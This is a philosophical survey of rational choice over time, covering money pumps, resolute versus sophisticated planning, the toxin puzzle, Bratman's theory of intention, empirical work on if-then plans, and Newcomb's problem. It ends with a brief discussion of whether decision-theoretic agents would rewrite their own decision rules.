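Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, block this escape by changing the order of the offers and ending the dealings as soon as the professor accepts one. The dean first offers to let her keep her full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he offers to swap it for the associate professorship. If she refuses that too, he offers to swap it for the assistant professorship.

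At the last offer she would become an assistant professor, since she prefers that to a full professorship. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between ending up as an associate professor or an assistant professor, and she would take the associate post. So at the first offer she is choosing between that post and staying a full professor with $20 less, and she pays the $20.

Here the weaker assumption is enough. Suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer. Then she will still trust herself to choose rationally at the second. If it were rational to refuse that offer too, she would go on to become an assistant professor, which she likes less than the post she had just refused. So she would accept the second offer and become an associate professor. But she would rather have paid the $20, so it was not rational to refuse the first offer. The argument doesn't depend on what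 she might do after an irrational refusal. The second pump against people who violate independence has the same form, since paying the trader's first fee ends the dealings.

The loss can be large. Suppose she would always pay one cent more to move up a step in her cycle, however much she was already paying. The dean can then prepare a list of about a hundred million offers, each one cent cheaper than the one before, ending with an assistant professorship for one cent. By the same reasoning, she accepts the first offer and pays $1,000,000.02 to keep her job.

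*The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (Gustafsson 2024) explains the $20 version using only one-syllable words. Gustafsson notes that philosophers were still replying to money pumps with foresight in 2020 and 2022, which may be why he made the explanation so simple.

Other philosophers have tried to do without backward induction. In Tom Dougherty's money pump, you start with one unit of each of three goods, and each of three trades improves your holdings whatever you do about the other two. After all three, you have the same goods and less money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that the pump works only for goods that come in units, and only if having more of one doesn't change how much you want another. The pump also assumes that accepting one trade can't make you behave irrationally at the next, so it doesn't entirely avoid the problem of trusting yourself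 to choose rationally later.

### Is the professor irrational?

Rabinowicz thinks a money pump can't show this by itself, because people can have good reasons for circular preferences. He takes an example from the philosopher George Schumm, in which you compare three boxes of Christmas ornaments. Each contains a red, a blue and a green ball, and you can't see small differences in shade. The second box has a nicer blue ball than the first, and you can't tell their other balls apart. In the same way, the third box beats the second on green, and the first beats the third on red. Each preference is sensible, but together they form a cycle.

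Rabinowicz also describes a couple who own things jointly but trade separately. The wife's ranking, from best to worst, is *y*, *x*, *z*, while her husband prefers *z* to *y*. A trader can swap *x* for *y* with her, *y* for *z* with him, and *z* for *x* with her, charging a fee each time. The couple lose money although neither has circular preferences or makes an irrational trade. Rabinowicz compares a person at different times to this couple. Better coordination among the person's choices would be good, but rationality does not require it.

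The comparison is weaker for the professor than for the couple. The wife can blame her husband's tastes, whereas the professor has the same preferences at every meeting and knows it. Someone might defend the professor by saying that she could never really have kept her post for free, because she couldn't make her later self refuse the dean's offers. Gustafsson agrees that this makes it rational to pay the $20, but says he is criticizing her preferences, which are the reason she couldn't trust herself to refuse. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the ornaments case, where giving up any one of the three preferences means ignoring a difference you can see. It also assumes separability, which a resolute professor would reject.

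## Is resolute choice rational?

The professor could keep her post without paying anything by refusing all the dean's offers. But at the last offer she would have to turn down the assistant professorship, which she prefers to her current post, only because she had planned to. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* is the best-known defence of sticking to a plan in this way.

### Four conditions that conflict

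McClennen breaks rational choice over time into four conditions. Raiffa's version of Allais's problem shows how they conflict. In it, you plan before the draw to gamble for $5 million if the card is blue, but once you hold a blue card you prefer the sure $1 million.

- Simple reduction: if you make a single choice at the start, you judge each option only by the chances of its final outcomes.
- Agreement between plans and steps: it makes no difference whether you settle the whole plan at the start, for instance by programming a machine to carry it out, or make each choice when you come to it.
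- Dynamic consistency: the plans you accept at the start are the ones you still accept at each later node they lead to.
- Separability: at each node, you choose as you would if the problem began there.

Together, these four conditions imply that you can rank your options consistently and that your ranking satisfies independence, so someone with Allais's preferences must give up at least one of them. Lotito sets out which one each planner gives up. McClennen argues in *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of the book, that Hammond relied on closely related conditions when he derived expected utility from the principle that acts should be valued by their consequences.

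| Planner | Condition given up | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Dynamic consistency | Plans to gamble, then takes the million |
| Sophisticated | Agreement between plans and steps | Would program a machine to gamble, but without one expects to take the million |
| Resolute | Separability | Plans to gamble and does, although they would take the million if there had been no draw |

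Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, takes another approach, keeping dynamic consistency and separability but dropping a reduction condition, so that it can matter when you find out what you have won. You might prefer a lottery drawn next month to one with the same odds drawn tonight, because you can hope for longer. This makes good sense of someone who cares about the wait, but it explains less about someone who draws a card and chooses a minute later.

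McClennen accepts in another chapter, *Conclusions* (1990), that the proof doesn't show which condition to drop. People who find separability plausible can say that a plan is available to you only if you will carry it out, and then qualify the requirement that plans and steps agree. McClennen needs a different argument to show that resolute choice is better.

### Doing without the trader

The argument for resolute choice compares what each planner ends up with. In Gustafsson's example, you hold the gamble and a trader will offer you the million if the card is blue. A sophisticated planner pays the trader $100 not to make the offer. In a similar case in McClennen's *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), the sophisticated planner buys such a service for a modest fee, although he would do better "by simply serving (without a fee) as his own agent". In Gustafsson's example, a resolute planner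 pays nothing and turns down the million if the trader offers it, so he ends up $100 better off than the sophisticated planner whichever card comes up and however the gamble turns out. Both planners started with the same preferences, and by those preferences it is better to be resolute.

This argument is strong when resolute choice saves a fee. If nobody sells commitment, the sophisticated planner takes the million on a blue card, and neither planner does better in every case, so McClennen needs another reason to prefer resoluteness. In later work, which *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* reconstructs, he argued that resolute choice is advantageous when you rank its result at least as high as the result of sophisticated choice at every point in time, and higher at some point.

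The television example passes this test. The sophisticated planner watches nothing and the resolute planner watches one episode, which you prefer to nothing both before and after watching it. The card game without a trader fails the test because, once you hold a blue card, you would rather have been sophisticated and be taking the million. So McClennen's later standard does not support gambling there, unless your ranking before the draw has some special authority.

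Thoma objects that even where every temporary self gains, the later one never agreed to the plan. She imagines a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest in the hope of getting help in return. The farmer has gained, and returning the favour might be kind, but refusing is not irrational if he doesn't care about being kind.

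Adrian Piper argues in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that McClennen's view extends further than he intended. McClennen describes a resolution that you can defend both when you make it and when you act on it. In a footnote, he also considers whether you might be guided by what you *would* have resolved if you had thought about the matter earlier. Piper thinks McClennen's view implies that you can be, so you could be resolute without ever having made a plan. Updateless decision theories take this idea much further.

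### Drinking the toxin

McClennen's critics also object that resolute choice is impossible. They grant that people can make resolutions, but argue that people later choose as they would if the problem began at that point, so someone who sets out to be resolute behaves like a naive planner. If so, no one can save the $100 by being resolute, and the sophisticated planner who pays it has not passed up a chance to keep it.

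Kavka's toxin puzzle is a hard test of this objection. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. Suppose the million has a utility of 100 for you and the day of illness has a utility of −1.

| What you do | Value to you |
|---|---|
| Intend to drink, and drink | 99 |
| Intend to drink, but don't | 100 |
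| Never form the intention | 0 |

By the afternoon, drinking can only lower your payoff by 1, and if you know this at midnight, you can't sincerely intend to drink. Kavka concluded that you can't form an intention just because having it would be useful; you also need a reason to do what you intend.

A sophisticated planner would pay 10 for a machine that made them drink the toxin, leaving them with 89, but Kavka's billionaire does not allow such arrangements. The sophisticated planner therefore gets nothing, while a resolute planner, if any exist, forms the intention, collects the money and drinks the toxin.

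David Gauthier argued that drinking the toxin is rational. In his 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", he proposed that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve a person's aims, and call an action rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. Someone who considers only what lies ahead gets 0 from the billionaire. Before drinking, someone who deliberates in Gauthier's way compares how well they would have done if they had never formed the intention to drink, which is 0, with how well they will do if they act on it, which is 99, so they drink.

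*Money-Pump Arguments* replies to this kind of reasoning. Comparing 99 with 0 gives you a good reason to adopt the plan, but by the afternoon you can no longer get the 0 and can choose only between 99 and 100. Gauthier asks you to compare drinking with something that is no longer an option, and separability rules out that comparison.

Another difficulty is that a beneficial way of thinking can still lead to irrational acts. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make his actions under its influence rational. Gauthier could answer that the only purpose of rationality is to serve our aims, so there is no higher standard by which the most successful way of deliberating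 could be mistaken. This answer is consistent, but his treatment of threats makes it hard to maintain.

### Promises that pay and threats that fail

Gauthier's main example, taken from David Hume, is about two farmers who can help each other with the harvest. Suppose each gets 1 by working alone and 2 if they help each other, while a farmer who receives help without returning it gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Ann's field ripens first. If Bob helps her, she will get 3 by not helping him in return and only 2 by helping him. Bob foresees this and doesn't help her, so each gets 1.

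If Ann can sincerely assure Bob that she will return his help, both can get 2. When her turn comes, she asks Gauthier's two questions. She would have got 1 without the assurance and gets 2 by keeping it, so she helps. McClennen had a similar hope, and in *Rethinking rational cooperation* he proposed extending his argument from people coordinating with their future selves to people coordinating with each other.

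The argument depends on Bob being able to tell whether Ann's assurance is sincere. If she can fake sincerity, the way of deliberating that works best for her is one that leads her to give the assurance and then break it, which gets her 3.

Threats are a harder case for resolute choice. Suppose you own the only café in a village, which is worth 10 to you. If a rival opens, you will share the trade and get 5. You threaten to give coffee away until both cafés close, which would leave you with 1. If rivals believe you, nine in ten stay away. An owner known to carry out threats therefore averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, while an owner known to back down gets 5.

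If the most profitable way of deliberating determines which actions are rational, then you should ruin yourself when the tenth rival opens, even though it is too late to deter anyone. Gauthier accepted this kind of conclusion in a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence, arguing that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate when deterrence has failed.

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind. Under his two questions, you drop the failed threat, because carrying it out leaves you with 1 and you would have got 5 if you had never made it. This result is much more sensible, but a rival who knows how you deliberate will ignore the threat, so you get 5 when you could have averaged 9.1. Asking the two questions is therefore not the most profitable way for a café owner to deliberate. If the money justifies drinking the toxin, Gauthier has to explain why a larger average profit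 does not justify the price war. We may well think that people should keep promises that have helped them and abandon threats that have failed, but the reason can't simply be that doing so is most profitable.

### A moving standard

In all of these examples, the person's preferences stay the same, so it is at least clear what "pays" means. Thoma argues that Gauthier's reasoning fails in cases of temptation because preferences change. After one episode, you prefer to watch another, so the way of deliberating that best serves your preferences at that point lets you watch it.

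Gauthier suggested in 1997 that even a tempted person usually wants to resist similar temptations in the future. While you long for the second episode, you would still prefer to stop after one tomorrow. He called these "vanishing point" preferences and thought the best policy was to act on them every time. But as Thoma points out, you would like a policy of resisting on every day except today even more. To rule this out, Gauthier has to assume that you must treat similar cases alike, which pursuing your ends effectively does not require.

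Thoma herself suggests that your preferences at a given moment may not always reflect what you want. If you wanted to finish your work all along, and your longing for another episode doesn't reflect this, then stopping is rational whether or not you had a plan. If what you want has really changed, Gauthier's argument fails.

Thoma allows one intermediate case. Throughout the evening, your deeper desires may leave open whether one episode or two is better, though they clearly rank one above none. Sticking to one ranking would then keep you from ending up with none. Thoma thinks only some real temptations are like this. In those cases, the resolution settles what your desires leave open, so keeping it doesn't require you to act against them.

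### Acting against a preference or changing it

McClennen's account of what happens at the moment of choice can be read in two ways. Lotito describes a resolute planner who carries out the plan even when it requires a choice they now disprefer, which sounds like an internal commitment. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* describes McClennen's earlier self as adopting a rule that shapes the later self's preferences. On this reading, someone who planned to gamble wants to gamble when the blue card comes up.

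Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all.

| Version | What happens once you adopt a plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | You follow it although you prefer not to | If the preference takes in everything you care about, defying it is irrational |
| Revision | You come to prefer following it | If you need new preferences to escape exploitation, the old ones were at fault |
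| Constraint | You can no longer depart from it | You obviously still can |
| Second-order | A separate preference for being steadfast outweighs the others | Your overall preferences should already include it |
| Fine-grained | Keeping to the plan counts as part of the outcome | Having once made a plan is no reason to care about it now |
| Conservative | You follow it unless you prefer to do something else | If you have no preference either way, there is nothing irrational about switching |

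The last version could not help the professor, because she prefers to accept the dean's final offer. It would help people facing Hedden's holidays or Abraham's choice, who end up worse off by switching between options they can't rank.

Most of the others fall on one side of a dilemma. If the plan leaves your preferences as they were, following it means acting against them, and if it changes them, you are no longer the person whose preferences were in question. The second half is more convincing against the professor than against the card player. To keep her job, the professor has to stop preferring an assistant professorship to a full one, which means giving up part of her cycle. The card player can keep both of the preferences that Allais described, since they concern choices made before any card is drawn. She changes only her preference after a blue card. Gustafsson would say that this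 preference should match the one she would have if there had been no draw, but that again assumes separability.

Gustafsson also argues that if you can resolve to refuse every offer, the resolution is an extra option that belongs in the decision tree. Suppose that making it would take so much effort that the professor would rather lose $30. She then does better to pay the dean his $20. Gustafsson needs only one possible case like this, because he assumes that if a set of preferences forces you to act irrationally in one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. On that assumption, a defender can't answer him by replying that most resolutions take much less effort.

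His objection to caring about plans is more open to dispute. Decision theorists usually let people want anything, provided their wants are consistent, and Gustafsson acknowledges that he departs from this by ruling out a preference for keeping to one's plans. It isn't obvious why someone may rationally care about her job title but not about keeping to her plans. Still, this defence covers only people who care about keeping to their plans, so a professor who cares only about posts and money will take the last offer.

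### Does separability beg the question?

McClennen's defenders object more generally that the money pumps, which are meant to show that violating independence is irrational, work only if the agent accepts separability. Independence requires her to ignore what a red card would pay when she chooses before the draw, and separability requires her to ignore it when she chooses after. Someone who thinks the red cards matter has little reason to accept separability if she rejects independence.

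The complaint has some force, but separability and independence are different principles, since naive and sophisticated planners accept separability and still violate independence. Separability also has independent appeal. Thoma describes the worry about resolute choice as a fear of being moved by the "dead hand of the past", since a plan that no longer serves anything you want seems to give you no reason to follow it. The complaint also does not help the professor, because her preferences form a cycle, her choices involve no chance, and separability does not rule out cyclic preferences.

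Circular preferences can nevertheless make a plan look sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice, revised in 2025, describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can receive $10,000 for going up one setting, but he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up by one. But the highest settings are agony, and he would much rather be at 0.

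If he takes each choice as it comes, he ends up rich and in agony. Now suppose he is a sophisticated planner who prefers the higher of two settings when they are fewer than 250 apart and the lower one otherwise. From any setting above 750 he would go on to 1,000, so he would stop at 750. From any setting between 500 and 750 he would go on to 750, so he would stop at 500. By the same reasoning he would stop at 250, so he never leaves 0. He gets no money, although he prefers every setting from 1 to 249 to 0.

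Quinn's advice was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. If the man stops at setting 100, he refuses another $10,000 for a change he can't feel, but he keeps a million dollars and has very little pain. Gustafsson would blame the man's preferences, but that doesn't help him decide where to stop. According to the Stanford entry, Chrisoula Andreou argued in 2023 that rationality also depends on judgments other than preferences, such as that a life of agony is unacceptable. If she is right, he has a reason to stop somewhere before the current becomes unbearable, and the plan settles where. This is a better case for resolute choice than the toxin puzzle, where only the plan counts in favour of drinking.

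### Wise choice

Rabinowicz proposed a position between sophisticated and resolute choice in a 1995 article. A wise chooser looks ahead and adopts only plans that she expects to carry out, as a sophisticated planner does. But she allows that adopting a plan may change her later preferences, so she rejects separability. She also rejects the agreement between plans and steps, because she might abandon a plan that would be best if a machine carried it out.

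In the television example, after the first episode you value watching a second at 7 and stopping at 5. If guilt about breaking a resolution would lower the value of the second episode to 4, you can resolve to stop, start watching and get the full 10. If guilt would lower it only to 6, you would watch the second episode anyway, so you should buy the timer or leave the television off. If you think the resolution will hold with probability *q*, starting without the timer is worth 2 + 8*q* to you, which is better than the 9 you would get with the timer only if *q* is above seven eighths.

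This is good practical advice, and it answers the charge that resolute planners must act against their own preferences. It also makes the possibility of resolute choice depend on the person. A wise chooser can win Kavka's million only if intending to drink the toxin would make her want to drink it. Few people could honestly predict that about themselves, but many can predict that they will want to finish a run they have started.

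Wise choice doesn't settle whether it is rational for a plan to change what you want. Someone who agrees with Gustafsson will see the wise chooser as a sophisticated planner who has correctly predicted her own irrationality and used it. McClennen's later argument gives a reason for the change in cases like the television, where the chooser, even while tempted, prefers the plan's result to what she would have had without it. But it gives no reason in the card game without a trader, where the player who gambles on a blue card gives up a million dollars she would rather have.

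## When should an adopted plan be reconsidered?

McClennen and his critics argue about how much an earlier plan should count when someone stops at a node and compares their options. But people usually carry out their plans without comparing anything. You decide on Monday to take the six o'clock train on Friday, and on Friday you go to the station. The philosopher Michael Bratman built his theory of intention on this fact, and for him the first question is when you should reopen a decision at all.

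### Why people decide in advance

Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons why people plan ahead instead of making each decision when it arises. Deliberating takes time, and they often have little of it when they have to act. They also have to coordinate what they do today with what they will do later and with what others will do.

His example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention leaves most of the details open, but it requires him to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. His other plans rule out some of the options. He can't take the afternoon limo because he is meeting an old friend then, so he compares only the cab and the bus on speed, convenience and cost.

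Plans can serve this purpose only if they meet three norms. They must be consistent, meaning you could carry them all out if your beliefs are true. They must have means-end coherence, meaning you settle how to do what you intend in time to do it. Someone who intends to catch a flight but never decides how to reach the airport violates this norm. Plans must also be stable, because if Bratman reopened the question of Sunday's flight every hour, his spouse couldn't plan to meet him.

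### Habits of reconsidering

Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre, and on the way you learn that a string quartet is playing nearby. If you stopped to think, you would choose the quartet. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best so far. On that view, you have no reason to stick to your plan once your information changes.

Bratman replies that reconsidering has disadvantages. You may have to look for tickets and rearrange whatever you had planned around the play, and you may miss the opening. If the play is worth 10 to you and these disadvantages amount to 2, it is reasonable to go to the play when the quartet is worth 11, but better to reconsider when it is worth 15.

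You can't make this calculation every time without doing the deliberation you want to avoid, so people rely on habits. For Bratman, a habit of reconsidering is reasonable if it serves your desires well enough in the long run, and keeping a plan is reasonable when such a habit leads you not to reconsider it. Other people also benefit from these habits. A friend who knows that you rarely cancel lunch will go further out of her way to meet you.

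J. J. C. Smart had attacked a similar two-level view in ethics. He argued that if you keep promises only because the practice has good results, it is "rule-worship" to keep one when you can see that breaking it would be better. Bratman therefore holds that you must reconsider a plan when you would obviously do better to, even after counting the costs, unless you have reason to distrust your own judgment. Here he disagrees with McClennen. On the afternoon when you are due to drink Kavka's toxin, you would obviously do better not to, so for Bratman a good habit of keeping plans doesn't make drinking reasonable.

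Bratman suspects that the limit doesn't apply to someone designing an artificial planner. A reflective person has to justify both the habit and the particular act to herself, but a designer can build in whichever habit works best on average, even if the program will sometimes stick to a plan it would do better to drop.

### Slow worlds and fast ones

In 1991 the computer scientists David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested different habits of reconsidering plans in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which a program scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. Their "bold" agents finished a plan before considering another, while their "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. According to the usual summary of the results, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time deliberating, but cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because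 they gave up sooner on holes that had vanished.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and could build stockpiles. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agents outscored the least committed at every rate. The gap was widest at intermediate rates and not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest. In a slow world, few new options arise, and an agent has time to consider them. In a very fast one, agents complete so few tasks that ignoring a good opportunity substantially lowers their score.

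Pollack's results don't show the advantage for cautious agents that the usual summary describes. Her strategy let an agent break off its plan for an option that looked important enough, which may be why commitment never hurt. Both experiments support Bratman's claim that keeping plans helps agents who need time to think. But the programs' goals never changed, so we can't draw conclusions about temptation from the results.

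### Can a decision create a reason?

Suppose that going to Scotland by train would be worth 12 to you and driving would be worth 10, and you carelessly decide to drive. If your decision added 3 to the value of driving, the worse choice would become the better one just because you had made it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and it is the main objection to treating intentions as reasons.

Nobody disputes that a decision can lead to new reasons. Once you have paid for a hire car and told your cousin when to expect you, changing your mind would waste money and inconvenience your cousin. The objection is about the decision itself, before anything else has changed.

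Bratman answers that a plan affects which options you consider and how easily you reopen the question, but doesn't add weight to either side. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) adds that even when you reopen it, the plan puts the burden of proof on the alternative. A clear preference for the alternative normally meets that burden, so once you notice the train is better, you should take it.

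In reply, Broome defends the norm of means-end coherence. If you intend to drive and believe that you must hire a car to do so, you are required either to hire the car or to stop intending to drive. You can satisfy this requirement by deciding to take the train instead, so it doesn't give you a reason to hire the car.

### Regret and self-governance

None of this yet helps with temptation, where people do reconsider and prefer the alternative. Bratman's example is someone who likes wine with dinner but can't work after a second glass, so she adopts a policy of having only one. Each evening, after the first glass, she briefly values having a second "just this once" more than refraining, though she still thinks one glass a night is the better pattern.

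His answer is the no-regret condition, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) divide into two parts: you would be glad at the end of the plan if you kept the resolution, and you would regret breaking it. The drinker's resolution meets both parts. Someone who has won Kavka's million fails the second, because he wouldn't regret leaving the toxin in the glass. The condition therefore supports willpower without supporting drinking the toxin, whereas McClennen's theory can't support the first without the second.

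It is less clear why later regret should have this authority. Bratman says that planners normally identify with how they will see things later. But suppose you resolve to finish a degree, expect a tempting job offer, and know that you would be happy with either choice. You wouldn't regret leaving, so the condition doesn't support refusing the offer, although refusing seems perfectly reasonable.

Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, notes that Bratman first defended stability on practical grounds and later based the no-regret condition on an account of which attitudes establish where a person stands. The drinker's policy organises her evenings over months, while her wish for a second glass concerns only tonight. The policy therefore better represents where she stands, and she governs herself by following it. Bratman defends the other norms in a similar way in essays collected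 as *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018). Someone whose plans conflict has no clear standpoint from which to run her life, so anyone who wants to govern herself has a reason to keep her plans consistent.

Hinchman prefers to explain the stability of intentions by self-trust. When you form an intention, you expect your later self to rely on it. You can't coherently expect this if you foresee asking afterwards how you could have trusted the intention.

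A miser's policies organise his life as thoroughly as the drinker's organise hers, so by Bratman's account he too governs himself when he refuses to buy a coat. Bratman can accept this because he asks only what is rational given a person's commitments, not whether those commitments are worth having. Bratman explains how willpower can be rational, but his account doesn't distinguish a wise resolution from an obsession.

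### When temptation changes your mind

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton treats a resolution as an intention that people form because they expect to be tempted. Bruxvoort explains in *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) that it consists of an intention to do something and a second intention not to let the first be deflected. The second intention makes the first harder to reconsider but adds no reason to act, so the account avoids bootstrapping.

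Holton distinguishes two ways of resisting temptation. You can decline to reconsider your resolution, perhaps reminding yourself why you made it, or you can reconsider, conclude that you should give in, and hold firm anyway. He defends the first. If you resolved to stop at one drink but then reconsider and sincerely judge that a second would be best, he thinks it can be rational to have it.

This matters because, according to Holton, temptation often works by changing people's judgment, which he calls judgment shift. He thinks the shift can begin when a person realizes they are likely to give in. A person whose judgment has shifted can't draw on the belief that resisting is best, because they no longer hold it.

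Alida Liberman objects that the second intention should then give way too. If you long to know what happens in the next episode, that longing should also tempt you to reconsider your decision to turn off the television. She proposes that a resolution combines an intention with a desire not to reconsider it. That desire can survive temptation because you also want to be someone who carries out their plans. Bruxvoort doubts that the desire would resist temptation any better, and points out that effective people don't keep every resolution. For example, a runner who never skips a training session may end up injured. Bruxvoort advises developing a character that isn't tempted, which may be right but takes time.

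Liberman's objection is most convincing if people deliberate about whether to reconsider. It is weaker if they refrain from reconsidering out of habit, as Bratman thinks they usually do, because the habit can take effect before the longing turns into a judgment.

*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* can help someone whose judgment has already shifted, by treating the shift as a disagreement with her earlier self. Suppose the drinker has decided on 20 evenings that the occasion was a genuine exception, and still agreed the next morning only twice. That record gives her good reason to doubt the same judgment tonight, so her resolution doesn't have to create a reason against the second glass. This also fits Bratman's exception for people who distrust their own judgment. The approach won't help with a first temptation, when there is no record, or with a lasting change of values,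 when the earlier judgment never returns.

### Do plans help people follow through?

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people carry out their intentions more often if they attach each one to a cue, as in "If I feel hungry in the office, I will go and buy a salad". The cue is meant to prompt the action without further deliberation, so an if-then plan might give people the habit that Bratman's and Holton's accounts require.

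Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) report a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies with over 8,000 participants, in which if-then plans (implementation intentions) had an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. That would put the average person with such a plan ahead of about 74 percent of people without one. More recent estimates for particular groups and goals are smaller. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) reports an average of 0.31 over 42 studies, with large differences between studies.

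Three successive meta-analyses estimated the effect of if-then plans on healthy eating at 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, and the third estimate fell to 0.12 after a correction for publication bias. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) included only studies that used true if-then plans and also encouraged the control group to eat better. Across 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults, people with plans ate about two more portions of fruit and vegetables a week than the control groups, an effect of 0.20. Every study relied on what people said they had eaten.

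In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) counted gym visits. They asked some members to choose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks, and asked others to record when they had exercised in the past two. Planning had no effect on visits, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large one, although most members believed planning helped. The plans were ordinary schedules that weren't tied to a cue, so the result is weaker evidence against Gollwitzer's theory than against the general belief that making plans helps.

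Plans may work best when people have a single chance to act. In a 2011 study by Katherine Milkman and colleagues, prompting employees to plan their flu vaccination helped at sites with one vaccination day but not at sites with several. Someone who skips the gym on Tuesday can tell herself that she will go on Wednesday, but an employee who forgets the only vaccination day can't go later. None of these studies recorded whether people reconsidered, so they support Holton only indirectly.

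### Where should the self-torturer stop?

Quinn's self-torturer gets $10,000 each time he accepts an increase in current too small to feel, but he will be in agony if he always accepts. Suppose he follows Quinn's advice, plans to stop at setting 100, and gets there. If he could be sure of stopping at 101, he would never regret taking one more step, so the no-regret condition doesn't give him a reason to stop at 100. It gives him one only if he expects that, having broken this plan, he will break the next one too.

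Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argued in 2012 that the self-torturer doesn't need a precise plan. His aim of living without serious pain is a vague project, like writing a book. No particular hour of work is essential to a book, but someone who takes every hour off won't write it. Similarly, the self-torturer may take any particular step, as long as he doesn't take so many that his aim fails. If he planned to stop at 100 and stops at 130, he has done nothing irrational. This fits Tenenbaum's *Minimalism about Intention*, which argues that a theory of practical rationality should give the main role to actions and a far more modest one to intentions. But if he asks at every setting whether he may take one more step, the answer will always be yes, so he needs something else to make him stop.

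Andreou's answer gives the self-torturer more guidance, because it requires him to stop before any setting he judges unacceptable. Andreou bases the limit on the self-torturer's appraisal of where he would end up, whereas Tenenbaum and Raffman base it on the project he is pursuing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Duncan MacIntosh's point that the idea of an unacceptable situation needs more explanation. The self-torturer can't feel the difference between settings 700 and 701, so he will struggle to say why one could be acceptable and the other not. If he waits to decide until he is near an unacceptable setting, he faces the original puzzle again. He does better to pick a setting well below that point while he is still comfortable, even though the choice is somewhat arbitrary, and then not reconsider it.

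## Which decision theories would modify themselves if they could?

A person who wants to keep to a plan has to rely on habits, promises and locked accounts. A program that can edit its own code could instead replace the rule it uses to make decisions. Some leading theories of rational choice imply that agents who follow them should do this when somebody can predict what they will do, as in Kavka's toxin puzzle, even though their values stay the same.

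### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and next to it is an opaque box. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take it alone, or left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

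Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what you would expect if you learned that you had done it. If you take only the opaque box, there is a 99 percent chance that it is full, so you expect $990,000. If you take both, the chance is 1 percent and you expect $11,000, so an evidential agent takes one box. Causal decision theory considers only what an act causes. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and either way taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, so a causal agent takes both. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, cite a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 31 percent favoured taking both boxes and 21 percent favoured one.

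### When the predictor looks

Suppose that you follow causal decision theory and care only about money, and this morning you can turn yourself into someone who will take one box. If the predictor is going to examine you this afternoon, changing will probably cause her to fill the opaque box. Your expected payoff is then about $990,000 if you change and $11,000 if you don't, so you would pay up to $979,000 to change. If she examined you last night, changing would only lose you the $1,000 in the transparent box, so you stay as you are. If you don't know whether she has examined you yet, you should change if the chance that she hasn't is above 1 in 980.

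Causal agents are therefore dynamically inconsistent. Before the predictor examines them, they rank the plan to take one box best. Afterwards they would rather take both, although they have learned nothing unexpected. They are in the position of Kydland and Prescott's government, whose policy can no longer influence people who have already acted on their expectations. A naive causal agent plans to take one box, then takes both and usually finds the opaque one empty.

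A sophisticated causal agent buys a commitment device. In an example by Everitt, Leike and Hutter, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that obliges it to hand over $2,000 if it takes both boxes. After signing, it gets $1,000 less by taking both boxes than by taking one. A causal agent that signs before the prediction will take one box and end with $690,000 on average, but it would refuse to sign after the prediction. An evidential agent doesn't need the contract, because it would take one box anyway.

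Changing your decision rule helps only if the predictor would notice the change. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes predictors who could exist today because they would rely on statistical patterns in people's characteristics and histories. They would be right much less than 99 percent of the time, but an evidential agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent. Neal thinks taking both boxes is clearly rational in these realistic cases. A predictor who goes by your age and school grades won't fill the box because you changed your decision rule this morning, so a causal agent would have no reason to change it.

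Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts, so you could not tell whether you were the person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it. If you think there is an even chance that you are the simulation, and want the person to be rich, taking one box is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both. A causal agent would therefore take one box without modifying itself. This is a good answer for human choosers, but it may not cover programs, since a predictor might deduce what a program will do from its code without running it.

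### What a causal agent turns into
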